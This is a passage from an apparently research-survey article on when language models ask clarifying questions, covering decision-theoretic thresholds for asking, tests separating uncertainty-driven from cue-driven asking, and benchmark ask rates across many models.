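# Clarifying questions in trained language models as evidence about learned uncertainty

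## What a clarifying question can show about uncertainty

In research on language models, a clarifying question asks the user for an answer that would settle what their request means. Assistants built on these models ask such questions occasionally, but more often they choose an interpretation of the request and respond to that. Clarifying questions matter in practice because a wrong guess wastes the user's time or does damage. They also matter for AI safety, because an assistant that is uncertain about what people want can gain by asking them, so people tend to take a question as a sign of uncertainty. Whether that inference is justified depends on what produced the question.

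Suppose a customer in a shop full of jackets types "What size is that jacket?" *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) starts from a similar case, where the natural reply is to ask which jacket. Suppose two models both reply "Which jacket do you mean?" The first asks because it gives each jacket in view about the same probability of being the one the customer means. The second asks without using any such estimate. It reproduces a pattern from its training dialogues, in which a shop assistant often said "Which one do you mean?" after a customer said "that" and named an item. Nobody could tell the two models apart from this one exchange, even though the second would ask the same question if there were only one jacket on the rail.

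### Ambiguous requests and two kinds of uncertainty

A request is ambiguous if it has several plausible readings or lacks a needed detail, so that different users who send it would want different responses. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) reserves "ambiguity" for expressions that have more than one meaning in themselves, and uses "underspecification" where the request and its context together leave several readings open. "Book a flight to London", an example from *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), contains no unclear word but leaves out the budget, the departure time and the traveller's patience with layovers. An assistant faces the same choice in both cases, so one term can cover both. Context still matters, because the same sentence can be ambiguous in one setting and clear in another.

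Not every question is a clarifying question. For example, "Would you like to add them to your cart?" does not clarify what the customer meant. Most of the questions that Khebour and Krishnaswamy got from a model they had not trained for the task were offers of this kind.

Intent uncertainty is doubt about what the user wants, which the user can resolve, while knowledge uncertainty is doubt about a fact of the world, which the user often cannot resolve. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" Even a model that can recall every release date lacks the country the user has in mind, and more training data would not supply it. Once the user names the country, the model may still lack the date, and the user cannot help with that. The distinction is imperfect because, as Kirchhof and colleagues point out, users sometimes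 lack the missing detail themselves.

The field's older division of uncertainty into epistemic (from lack of knowledge, reducible) and aleatoric (from randomness in the data, irreducible) fits intent uncertainty badly. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) classifies unclear intent as aleatoric, but a follow-up question can reduce it, which is one of the reasons Kirchhof and colleagues give for dropping the division in conversational settings. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) uses a third term, "denotational uncertainty", for a probability distribution over interpretations. This is very close to intent uncertainty as defined above.

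A formula shows why the two kinds are easy to confuse. Kirchhof and colleagues write it for the tasks a user might have in mind, and it works equally well for readings of a request:

P(answer | request) = sum over readings of P(answer | reading) × P(reading | request)

A model can be uncertain about its answer because the user's intent is unclear or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and the model knows the answer to each, with a different answer for each reading. Each answer then has a probability of 50%. The probabilities are the same if the request has one clear reading and the model considers two dates equally likely. So measuring how uncertain a model is about its answer does not show whether asking the user a question would help. *Clarify When Necessary* concludes that a system should look for requests where the intent is unclear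 and the system would know the answer once told what the user meant.

### Why an assistant would ask at all

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to example requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Learning from human preference ratings is reinforcement learning in which the reward is based on which responses people prefer.

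A model can ask clarifying questions without holding an estimate of what the user wants. Instruction tuning teaches it to ask wherever the examples ask. Preference ratings may well teach it not to ask. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that aiming for highly rated single responses discourages clarifying questions. A plausible reason is that a question has not yet helped anyone when it is rated.

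The assistance game, by contrast, gives the machine a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game between a human and a robot who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot earns more reward by acting on the right θ, so it benefits from information about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward therefore gives the robot an incentive to learn, even though learning is not part of its objective. In one example, a robot that is learning to make coffee asks what the button with the steam symbol is for. They also prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the state of the world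 and the robot's current belief about θ. For a robot that plays such a strategy, the wording of an instruction matters only through what it reveals about θ.

### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take effort to read and answer, and the benefit of asking may not justify that effort. Dong and colleagues adapt a standard method from decision theory, the value of information, to decide when a language-model agent should ask. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and computes the expected payoff of the best action under those probabilities. For each possible question, it considers every reply the user could give, updates the probabilities for each reply, and computes the best action's expected payoff again. It averages these payoffs, weighted by how probable the replies are, to get the expected payoff of asking first. The value of information is this average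 minus the expected payoff of acting now. The agent asks the best question if its value outweighs the user's effort, and otherwise acts.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtract 0.1 for each question. Let p be the probability of the most likely reading. Guessing that reading earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. If one question settles the matter and the model then answers correctly, asking earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking is therefore better when 2p − 1 is less than 0.9, which means p is below 0.95. With two equally likely jackets, a guess earns 0 on average, so asking is better. At p = 0.97, a guess earns 0.94, so a question would waste the customer's time even though some doubt remains.

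Other payoffs move the threshold. If a correct answer earns G, a wrong one loses L and a question costs c, asking pays when

(1 − p) × (G + L) > c

or, rearranged, when p is below 1 − c / (G + L). The table keeps the correct answer at +1.

| Payoff of a wrong answer | Cost of a question | Asking pays while p is below |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.50 |
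| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| −9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The left-hand side of the inequality is called expected regret. It is the average loss from acting on the best guess, compared with acting on full information. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask questions. In the model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret instead of jumping at a threshold. Because doubt (1 − p) and stakes (G + L) are multiplied, each matters more when the other is large. Slight doubt about an irreversible action can therefore justify a question, while a great deal of doubt about a trivial choice does not.

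The worked example assumes the model knows the answer once it knows the reading. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose an answer to the wrong reading is always wrong. The threshold becomes 1 − 0.05/r. It falls only to 0.90 at r = 0.5, but to 0.50 at r = 0.1, and when r is 0.05 or below, no question is worth asking, however unclear the request. This puts the condition from *Clarify When Necessary* into numbers. *CATWAY* (2026), which studies decisions by robots, makes a similar allowance by evaluating the option of asking as the penalty for the question plus the expected loss from the decision that follows.

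Users can also correct a wrong guess. A customer may type "no, the blue one" and get the right item a few seconds later. Suppose this detour reduces the value of the outcome by d in total. The expected value of guessing is then 1 − (1 − p)d, and if a question reduces the value by 0.1, asking is better only when (1 − p)d exceeds 0.1. With d = 0.2, the value of p below which the assistant should ask drops from 0.95 to 0.50; with d at 0.1 or less, asking is never better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in a conversational version of the assistance game, where they are another source of information about the user's intent. A model that guesses in casual chat may therefore be making a sensible choice, so a low rate of questions there is weak evidence that it has no uncertainty.

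Silence also calls for caution because the p in the rule is the model's own estimate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes a recurring finding that agents are overconfident. A model that assigns 0.97 to a reading that deserves 0.6 will guess instead of asking, which is the right choice given its estimate. Questions can therefore reveal at most the model's own uncertainty, which may be much lower than it should be.

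Ordinary assistants do not run this calculation as an explicit step, but Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add it outside the model. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, a language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program then simulates the user's reply to a candidate question under each hypothesis and compares the expected reward of asking with that of acting. By design, the system's questions result from uncertainty, though the scores may be poor. When a trained model asks a question without this explicit step, the rule is a standard for judging its behaviour.

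### Two explanations and how to separate them

In uncertainty-driven asking, a model asks because its own estimate of the user's intent gives substantial probability to several readings. In cue-driven asking, it asks because of wording, format or context that accompanied questions in training, whether or not the request is ambiguous. Kirchhof and colleagues describe cue-driven asking when they warn that a model may have learned "to ask certain questions in certain contexts" although it already has the information. They consider customer service, where agents collect the same details from everybody. A model trained on many such conversations could learn to ask for those details by reciting. They grant that this would mostly work for standardised exchanges, but the model could also ask for something the customer gave two messages earlier.

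The distinction between cue-driven and uncertainty-driven asking needs some care because a chat model has only text to go on. Every question it asks is, in a loose sense, a response to cues, and any estimate of the user's intent must also come from the text. Uncertainty-driven asking adds an intermediate step, an estimate that several different wordings can produce and that affects both which question the model asks and what it does with the reply. Cue-driven asking can serve users well as long as the cues coincide with real ambiguity. The difference shows when the cues appear without ambiguity, or ambiguity without the cues. It matters most for anyone who wants to infer a model's uncertainty about human aims from its questions about jackets. The well-known argument that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off depends on that uncertainty about human aims.

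A model may ask a clarifying question because of how a request is worded, not because it is uncertain. The ask rate is the share of requests to which a model responds with a clarifying question. If uncertainty drives the questions, the ask rate should rise with the ambiguity of a request even when its wording stays the same. Given "What size is that jacket?", the model should ask which jacket is meant if the shop has five, but answer if it has only one. A model that reacts only to the phrase "that jacket" will ask equally often in both cases. An equally good test is to vary the wording while keeping the ambiguity the same. A tentative phrasing and a brisk one should get questions equally often if they leave the same readings open.

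The inconvenience of a question and the stakes of a wrong answer should also affect how often a model asks. If the model is told that the user is in a hurry, or that the purchase is not refundable, the threshold for asking changes, so its ask rate should change for moderately ambiguous requests. Imitation gives no reason to expect this. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that their fine-tuned model learned which decision an ideal questioner makes in each state, but not how much the decision matters. Its training penalised a needless question and a wrong answer equally, as mismatches, so its decisions do not change with the inconvenience of asking. Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a method can respond to doubt while ignoring the stakes. Dong and colleagues compare their method with a simpler one that does this by asking whenever the model's stated confidence falls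 below a fixed number.

A clarifying question should also ask about the missing detail. If every jacket in view is the same brand, asking "Which brand?" leaves the model's belief unchanged, so the question has no value to offset the user's 0.1 penalty. If a traveller asks for a flight to London under £200, the model should ask about dates or layovers, and a question about budget would suggest that it is following a script. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues stress that a question can reduce uncertainty a good deal without improving the decision. For example, the model may not know whether the trip is for business or pleasure, but the reply has no value if the same flight is best in both cases.

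Finally, the answer should change what the model does, because under the rule a question has value only if at least one possible reply would lead to a different action. An experimenter can give the same question two different replies and check whether the final responses differ, and whether either differs from what the model would have said without asking. A model that asks which jacket the user means, then gives the size of the first one listed whatever the user says, has not used the reply. Here too, failure doesn't rule out uncertainty, since the model may have been in doubt and then handled the reply badly.

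Kirchhof and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field lacked metrics for whether an agent's questions honestly reflect its internal knowledge. The four predictions can be tested without such metrics because each concerns observable behaviour. None is decisive by itself. A model that imitates a good questioner could ask only in the shop with five jackets, ask about the right attribute and use the reply, but still not respond to costs.

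### Ask rate and selectivity gap

The ask rate is the easiest number to collect, but on its own it is not evidence of doubt. A model that opens every conversation with a question asks on 100% of ambiguous requests and 100% of clear ones. Its selectivity gap, which is the ask rate on ambiguous requests minus the ask rate on clear ones, is zero, the same as for a model that never asks. Models with the same overall ask rate can also have different gaps. If half the requests in a test set are ambiguous, a model that asks on 60% of the ambiguous requests and 10% of the clear ones has an overall ask rate of 35% and a gap of 50 points. A model that asks on a random 35% of all requests has a gap of zero.

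A model can also earn a high reward without being able to tell ambiguous requests from clear ones. Suppose the payoffs are again +1, −1 and 0.1, and each ambiguous request has two equally likely readings. If half of all requests are ambiguous, a model that never asks earns 0.5 on average, one that always asks earns 0.9, and one that asks only when the request is ambiguous earns 0.95. Always asking therefore achieves most of the possible gain over never asking. If only 5% are ambiguous, never asking earns 0.95, always asking earns 0.90, and asking selectively earns 0.995. Never asking and always asking earn the same when 10% of requests are ambiguous. Training on a reward like this can thus teach a model to always ask or never ask, and bring it close to the maximum score, before it learns to distinguish the two kinds of request.

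A large gap between the ask rates on ambiguous and clear requests is better evidence than a high ask rate, but it does not separate the two explanations either. Ambiguous and clear requests in a test set usually differ in other ways too. For example, the ambiguous ones may be shorter or contain more words like "that". Khebour and Krishnaswamy's fine-tuned model asked on every ambiguous request and on no clear one, a gap of 100 points. However, the model receives a list of the objects the customer might mean, and for a clear request the list has only one entry. Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that the model can tell from this list whether to ask. A model could therefore get the same score by considering what the customer wants or by just checking whether the list has more than one entry.

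## How often models ask when a request is ambiguous

In published tests, the share of ambiguous requests on which models ask a clarifying question runs from almost zero to about 90%. The tests cover trivia questions, open conversation and web research, and they differ nearly as much as the models do. There is also a very large study of coding agents in real use, but it sorts requests by complexity rather than ambiguity.

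### Trivia questions and support conversations

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) took 200 trivia questions and wrote an ambiguous version of each by removing a detail needed to understand it. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" No earlier conversation identifies "she", so the ambiguous version clearly calls for a clarifying question. They tested two OpenAI models of the time: davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which was trained further on demonstrations written by people.

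Kuhn and colleagues first told text-davinci-002 only that it was a question-answering bot talking to a user, and it almost never asked for clarification on either the ambiguous questions or their clear originals. They then added a sentence saying that the bot asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous or imprecise. With this prompt, the model asked about a few of the ambiguous questions and practically none of the originals. Accuracy over all 400 questions rose only from 34.25% to 37.5%.

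Accuracy was much higher, at 53.5%, when the prompt made the model ask every time, but the model then also asked about every clear request. The CLAM method first shows the model five labelled examples and has it judge whether the new question is ambiguous, then prompts for a clarifying question only if the answer is yes. This raised accuracy to 54.75% and avoided most needless questions. Kuhn and colleagues include a table that marks down correct answers that followed a needless question, and its figures imply 7 such answers under CLAM and 105 when the model always asked. So text-davinci-002 could separate ambiguous requests from clear ones quite well, but by default it didn't use that ability. Kuhn and colleagues guess that its training data contained few dialogues with clarifying questions, but they did not test this.

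*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compares messages from real human conversations, including ones between mental-health supporters and people seeking help, with what models wrote when given the same context. The researchers counted three kinds of "grounding acts", the moves speakers use to establish that they understand each other, and clarification was one of them. The models' messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. For example, if 40% of the human messages had one, about 9% of the models' would. When models did produce grounding acts, they often did so at different points from the humans.

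This figure is only weak evidence that models ask too little, though people often cite it for that claim. It combines clarification with the other two acts and doesn't separate ambiguous messages from clear ones. Human supporters may also ask questions partly to show that they are listening, which would raise their rate above what doubt alone would produce.

### Open conversation

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,020 ambiguous opening requests, 85 for each of twelve types of ambiguity. Language models wrote many of the requests, others came from existing datasets, and two human annotators removed bad items. Each request has a prepared clarifying question and six simulated replies to it, which makes 6,120 short dialogues. At each turn, the model being tested chooses whether to clarify or answer.

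Every opening request is ambiguous, so a model's accuracy on the first turn is its ask rate. In later turns, one of the six simulated users replies precisely with the missing detail, which makes the request nearly clear, and the model should then answer. Four others reply vaguely, off topic, with a contradiction or with a factual error, and the model should ask again. The table uses these scores to calculate a selectivity gap after the user's first reply. Its third column is the average accuracy with the four unhelpful users, and its fourth is 100 minus the accuracy with the precise user.

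| Model | Asks at opening request (%) | Asks after an unhelpful reply (%) | Asks after a precise reply (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78.9 | 73.6 | 6.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.1 | 88.4 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.7 | 82.8 | 30.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 30.8 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6 | 73.6 | 32.0 | 41.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 89.4 | 92.8 | 51.3 | 41.5 |
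| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.4 | 44.5 | 3.4 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 83.6 | 51.7 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1 | 94.1 | 63.2 | 30.9 |
| o3 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 44.1 | 24.1 |

The ask rate and the gap rank the models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asks again after 94% of unhelpful replies, more than any other model, but it also asks again after 63% of precise ones. Qwen-2.5-72B asks less often, but its gap is more than twice as large. Some of the questions asked after precise replies may be reasonable, because a precise reply settles only the detail that the prepared question was about. A user who says "Help me write a report" and then names the subject still hasn't said how long the report should be.

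The sixth simulated user refuses to clarify or tells the model to proceed. The request is still ambiguous, but another question is unlikely to produce an answer, so asking it has almost no value. Seven of the ten models still asked again more than half the time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 85.5% of cases. This behavior is easier to explain if the models learned to ask whenever a detail is missing than if they calculate the value of each question.

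Luo and colleagues instead conclude from their data that models ask too little and that the problem grows as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1, for example, scores 77.7% on the first turn and 56.9% on the second. Much of this decline seems to come from the scoring. For all ten models, the second-turn score is within one point of the first-turn score multiplied by the model's average accuracy after the first reply, which is about what we would expect if a dialogue counted as correct only when both decisions were right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the second decision alone is 72.1%. Six of the ten models ask more often after an unhelpful reply than at the opening. The concern does seem justified for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose ask rate drops from 87.4% to 44.5%.

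### Web research

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent rates. The researchers built DiscoBench, a benchmark for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web, and tested eleven models on it. All of the models were less than six months old at the time, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*. DiscoBench has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese. Each task is a chain of smaller questions, called checkpoints, and 463 of these checkpoints are ambiguous.

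Tao and colleagues created the ambiguity by making a detail less specific. One task asked about a studio's game that had won a bronze prize at a named awards event. The altered version says only that the game "won an award", which is true of two of the studio's games. An agent that picks the wrong one can carry on without noticing, because that game also has a publisher and a sequel or predecessor to look up. At each checkpoint the agent can search, ask the user or answer. If it asks about the missing detail, a simulated user supplies it.

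In the main test, the prompt contained no hint that the questions might be ambiguous. Nine of the models reached the same 146 ambiguous checkpoints, so their rates can be compared fairly. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked at 59.6% of them and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro at 48.6%. The other seven asked at between 23% and 32%, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 31.5%. Agents hardly ever asked before running at least one search, which is sensible if a search might resolve the ambiguity without interrupting the user.

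The agents rarely asked at clear checkpoints. Tao and colleagues report how often each agent was right to ask or proceed, and what share of its questions addressed a real ambiguity. If every checkpoint counts equally, these scores imply that no model asked at more than about 10% of clear checkpoints. The upper limit is about 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4% for Claude Opus 4.7, so their selectivity gaps are roughly 50 and 27 points. These agents therefore ask much less than the chat models Luo and colleagues tested, but few of their questions are needless.

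Agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of ambiguous checkpoints, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after a few searches and 51.9% for those that guessed after more than three. Tao and colleagues take the repeated searching as a sign that the agent had already found several candidates but failed to turn its uncertainty into a question. They may be right, but agents also search more when a checkpoint is hard, and hard checkpoints have lower pass rates whatever the agent knows. The agents also chose which checkpoints to ask about, so the gap of about 37 points between asking and guessing after a few searches doesn't cleanly measure how much asking helped.

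Gemini 3 Flash both played the user and judged each step, including whether a question was well aimed. The agent that asked most often comes from the same model family. The judge has little effect on the count of questions, because the program records asking as a separate action.

### Coding agents in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 in which people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for real work. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted Claude more often as complexity rose, but Claude's stops increased faster and were more than twice as frequent as interruptions on the most complex tasks. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If users interrupted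 in at least 5% of turns on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask in more than 10% of turns on those tasks.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of 500,000 stops.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
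| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% are clearly clarifying questions in the sense used here. Asking the user to choose between approaches also counts when the approaches would give the user different results, so the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 48%. Requests for test results or passwords may involve no uncertainty about what the user wants.

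Anthropic interprets the rise in clarifying questions on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". It adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode might affect the result. In Plan Mode, Claude Code writes a plan before it changes any files. If people turn it on mainly for big jobs, Claude will ask more questions on complex tasks because of the setting.

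A more basic problem is that a complex request isn't necessarily ambiguous. Translating a large program into another language is complex, but the request may leave almost nothing open if the old program's tests define what the new one must do. "Make the button bigger" is a simple request, but it leaves open which button and how much bigger. To show that Claude asks more when it is unsure what a request means, the study would have to compare ambiguous and clear requests of similar complexity, which it doesn't do.

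Complex tasks also give an agent more occasions to stop. If an agent had a fixed 1% chance of asking at every step, however ambiguous the request was, it would ask at least once in 9.6% of tasks with 10 steps and in 26% of tasks with 30 steps. Long tasks probably require credentials, test results and approvals more often too. The complexity ratings also came from Claude, which may judge a session full of questions to be more complex than the original request was.

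Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. This makes the questions less surprising, but the training could lead Claude to ask either because it is uncertain or because it is responding to cues in the request.

### What distorts the counts

In free conversation, another language model often judges which replies contain a clarifying question. If it counts every question mark, it will also count the offers that many assistants add to a complete answer, such as "Would you like more detail?" Suppose a model asks a real clarifying question on 5% of ambiguous requests and on no clear ones, and that 40% of its answers end with an offer. The judge will then report ask rates of 43% on ambiguous requests and 40% on clear ones. The model will appear to ask often, and almost as often on clear requests as on ambiguous ones, although it asks rarely and only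 when a request is ambiguous.

Some replies both answer and ask: "The blue one is a medium. Is that the one you meant?" Counting this as a question raises the ask rate, but counting it as an answer ignores that the model checked. Other replies address the ambiguity without asking a question, for example by giving the size of every jacket in view. A study that only looks for questions will count such a reply as a guess. ClarifyMT-Bench and DiscoBench avoid the problem by making the model pick a single action, but a choice between "clarify" and "answer" reminds the model that it may clarify. The opening ask rates of 53% to 89% in ClarifyMT-Bench are therefore probably higher than the same models would show in ordinary chat.

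An explicit invitation to ask can matter even more. Tao and colleagues ran their tasks a second time with a prompt that mentioned possible ambiguity and told the agent to ask when necessary. Across the ten models with usable results in both conditions, the average number of questions per task rose from 0.55 to 1.05. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 0.58 to 1.05 and Qwen3.6-Max from 0.07 to 0.42. The requests were the same, so their ambiguity cannot explain the increase. The questions may still be more than habit, because the agent can infer from the invitation that this user doesn't mind being asked, which gives it less reason to hold back. The effect of an invitation can also be small, as it was with text-davinci-002. A prompt that demands only the final answer discourages questions, so a low ask rate under such a prompt shows mainly that the model follows instructions.

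Reasoning effort also affects how often a model asks. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro asked a well-aimed question at 37.2% of ambiguous checkpoints with medium reasoning effort and 47.3% with high effort. Ask rates therefore depend on the prompt and settings as well as the model, so comparing rates from different studies as if they depended only on the model is risky.

The last problem is that some requests labeled "ambiguous" don't have several possible readings. The label fits the trivia pairs, because Kuhn and colleagues removed a name that the reader needs. But in DiscoBench, 27% of the ambiguous checkpoints contain a factual error instead. One task calls the Netherlands the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname that Tao and colleagues made up. Searches for it find nothing, so an agent that asks about it may be reacting to the lack of results rather than to several possible readings. Tao and colleagues found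 that agents often detect these errors more easily than the other kinds, so the errors probably raise the overall ask rate.

ClarifyMT-Bench depends more on judgement. On a 10% sample, its two annotators agreed in 86% of cases about whether to keep an item, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60. The benchmark gives "Tell me about quantum computing" as an example of a request with unclear scope. On such requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification 27% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 16.5%. Both asked more than 90% of the time when the goal was unclear, as in "Help me write a report". Luo and colleagues count the low figures as failures, but plenty of people who ask about quantum computing would be happy with an overview.

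Other annotators have used a different standard for ambiguity. In one dataset that Kuhn and colleagues used, people had rated search queries from 1 to 4 by how much clarification each query needed. Kuhn and colleagues treated queries rated 3 or 4 as ambiguous. By that standard, "Find condos in Florida" is ambiguous and "Tell me about Obama family tree" is clear. A model that responds to every "Tell me about" request with an overview would be right by this standard but wrong by that of ClarifyMT-Bench.

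## Models that recognise ambiguity and answer anyway

A model that guesses at an ambiguous request may be unable to recognise the ambiguity, or it may be able to recognise it but answer anyway, as text-davinci-002 did in Kuhn and colleagues' trivia tests. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) looked for the second pattern in ten later models, all released in 2025 or earlier: six from OpenAI, two Claude models and two Qwen models.

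### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators marked each question as having one reading or several. Of these, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. The dataset also contains about four rewrites of each ambiguous question, each spelling out a single reading.

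Su and Cardie first had each model answer the questions and scored the answers for accuracy. GPT-5-nano then judged whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate run, each model received a definition of ambiguity and labelled every question as ambiguous or unambiguous.

When the task was to answer, seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. Clarifying questions were very rare. GPT-4.1 asked on 0.3% of ambiguous questions, which is two out of 575. Claude-3.5-Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%, but it also asked on 5.4% of the clear questions, so its selectivity gap is slightly negative. The largest gap, for Claude-3.5-Sonnet, is about 2 points. (An appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models instead, so it is uncertain which Claude versions Su and Cardie used.)

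When asked to label the questions, eight of the models correctly labelled at least 60% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie call this contrast "knowing but not showing". However, many of the models called clear questions ambiguous nearly as often. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones. A model that guesses or always gives the same label scores 50%. The balanced accuracies in the table are calculated from the results without retrieved passages.

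| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous (%) | Calls clear questions ambiguous (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Asks on ambiguous questions (%) | Asks on clear questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 59.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 55.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
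| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 54.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 53.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 52.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 50.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The lowest-scoring models show very little ability to recognise ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B labels almost 70% of ambiguous questions correctly, but only because it calls most questions ambiguous. GPT-4 has the opposite bias, towards calling questions unambiguous. Even the best two models are only about 12 points above chance. When GPT-4.1 calls a question ambiguous, the annotators agree 66% of the time, but they labelled 57.5% of the whole sample ambiguous.

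Some of these apparent errors may be defensible, since annotators miss readings and other researchers define ambiguity relative to a particular model. But GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the rewrites ambiguous, even though they were meant to leave only one reading. Even when models correctly labelled a question ambiguous, they tended to explain that several people or things share a name, whereas people more often pointed to unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?"

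For the better models, verdicts and behaviour still differ. GPT-4.1 judges ambiguous questions to be ambiguous 24 points more often than clear ones, but the rate at which it asks clarifying questions differs by only 0.3 points. However, if it asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would interrupt more than half of the users whose questions were clear, so "knowing" overstates how reliable its judgement is.

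The set-up also gave the models little reason to ask. The prompt told them to answer, and no user was there to reply, so a question could not lead to a correct answer. Guessing often worked, since GPT-4.1's answer matched at least one accepted reading for 63.5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful, but they did not test this.

### The effect of retrieved passages

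AmbigQA supplies Wikipedia passages for each question, and Su and Cardie repeated all their tests with these in the prompt. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Models also asked fewer clarifying questions when given the passages. On ambiguous questions, Claude-3.5-Sonnet's ask rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3% and Claude-3.5-Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. The passages may help a model answer the question under each reading, but they do not show which reading the user has in mind.

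Adding passages often shifted verdicts towards "clear", whether or not the question was ambiguous. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 38.1% to 64.2% on clear questions but fell from 80.3% to 62.4% on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that the models treat the passages mainly as a cue that a question is answerable, and do not use them to work out whether several readings remain.

Their other results fit this explanation less well. A cue that pushed every verdict towards "unambiguous" should also make models better at recognising that the rewrites are clear, but accuracy on the rewrites fell for seven of the ten models, perhaps because the passages mention other readings. Balanced accuracy on the original questions rose by between 2 and 9 points for nine of the ten, so most models seem to get some useful information from the passages.

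When given passages, Claude-3.5-Sonnet labelled more ambiguous questions correctly (64.0%, up from 54.8%) and did no worse on clear ones, but it asked for clarification less often. However, an ask rate of 2.3% means only about 13 clarifying questions, too few to support a strong conclusion.

The drop on clear questions has a simpler explanation. Claude-3.5-Haiku's ask rate on them fell from 5.4% to 0.5%, while its accuracy rose by almost 20 points. Some of its questions may have come from knowledge uncertainty, meaning that it asked the user for more detail because it did not know the answer, even though the request was clear. It no longer had that reason to ask once the passages supplied the answer.

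### Models that ask and still answer wrongly

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after a model asks a clarifying question. The benchmark has 173 ambiguous questions about company filings, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese. For example, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" could refer to the whole company ($46.75 billion) or its Family of Apps segment ($62.87 billion). Each question has an intended reading, which a simulated user has in mind, and a default reading, which is meant to be what a non-expert would assume. These labels are sometimes odd. In the Meta example, the default is the segment, although the whole company seems more natural.

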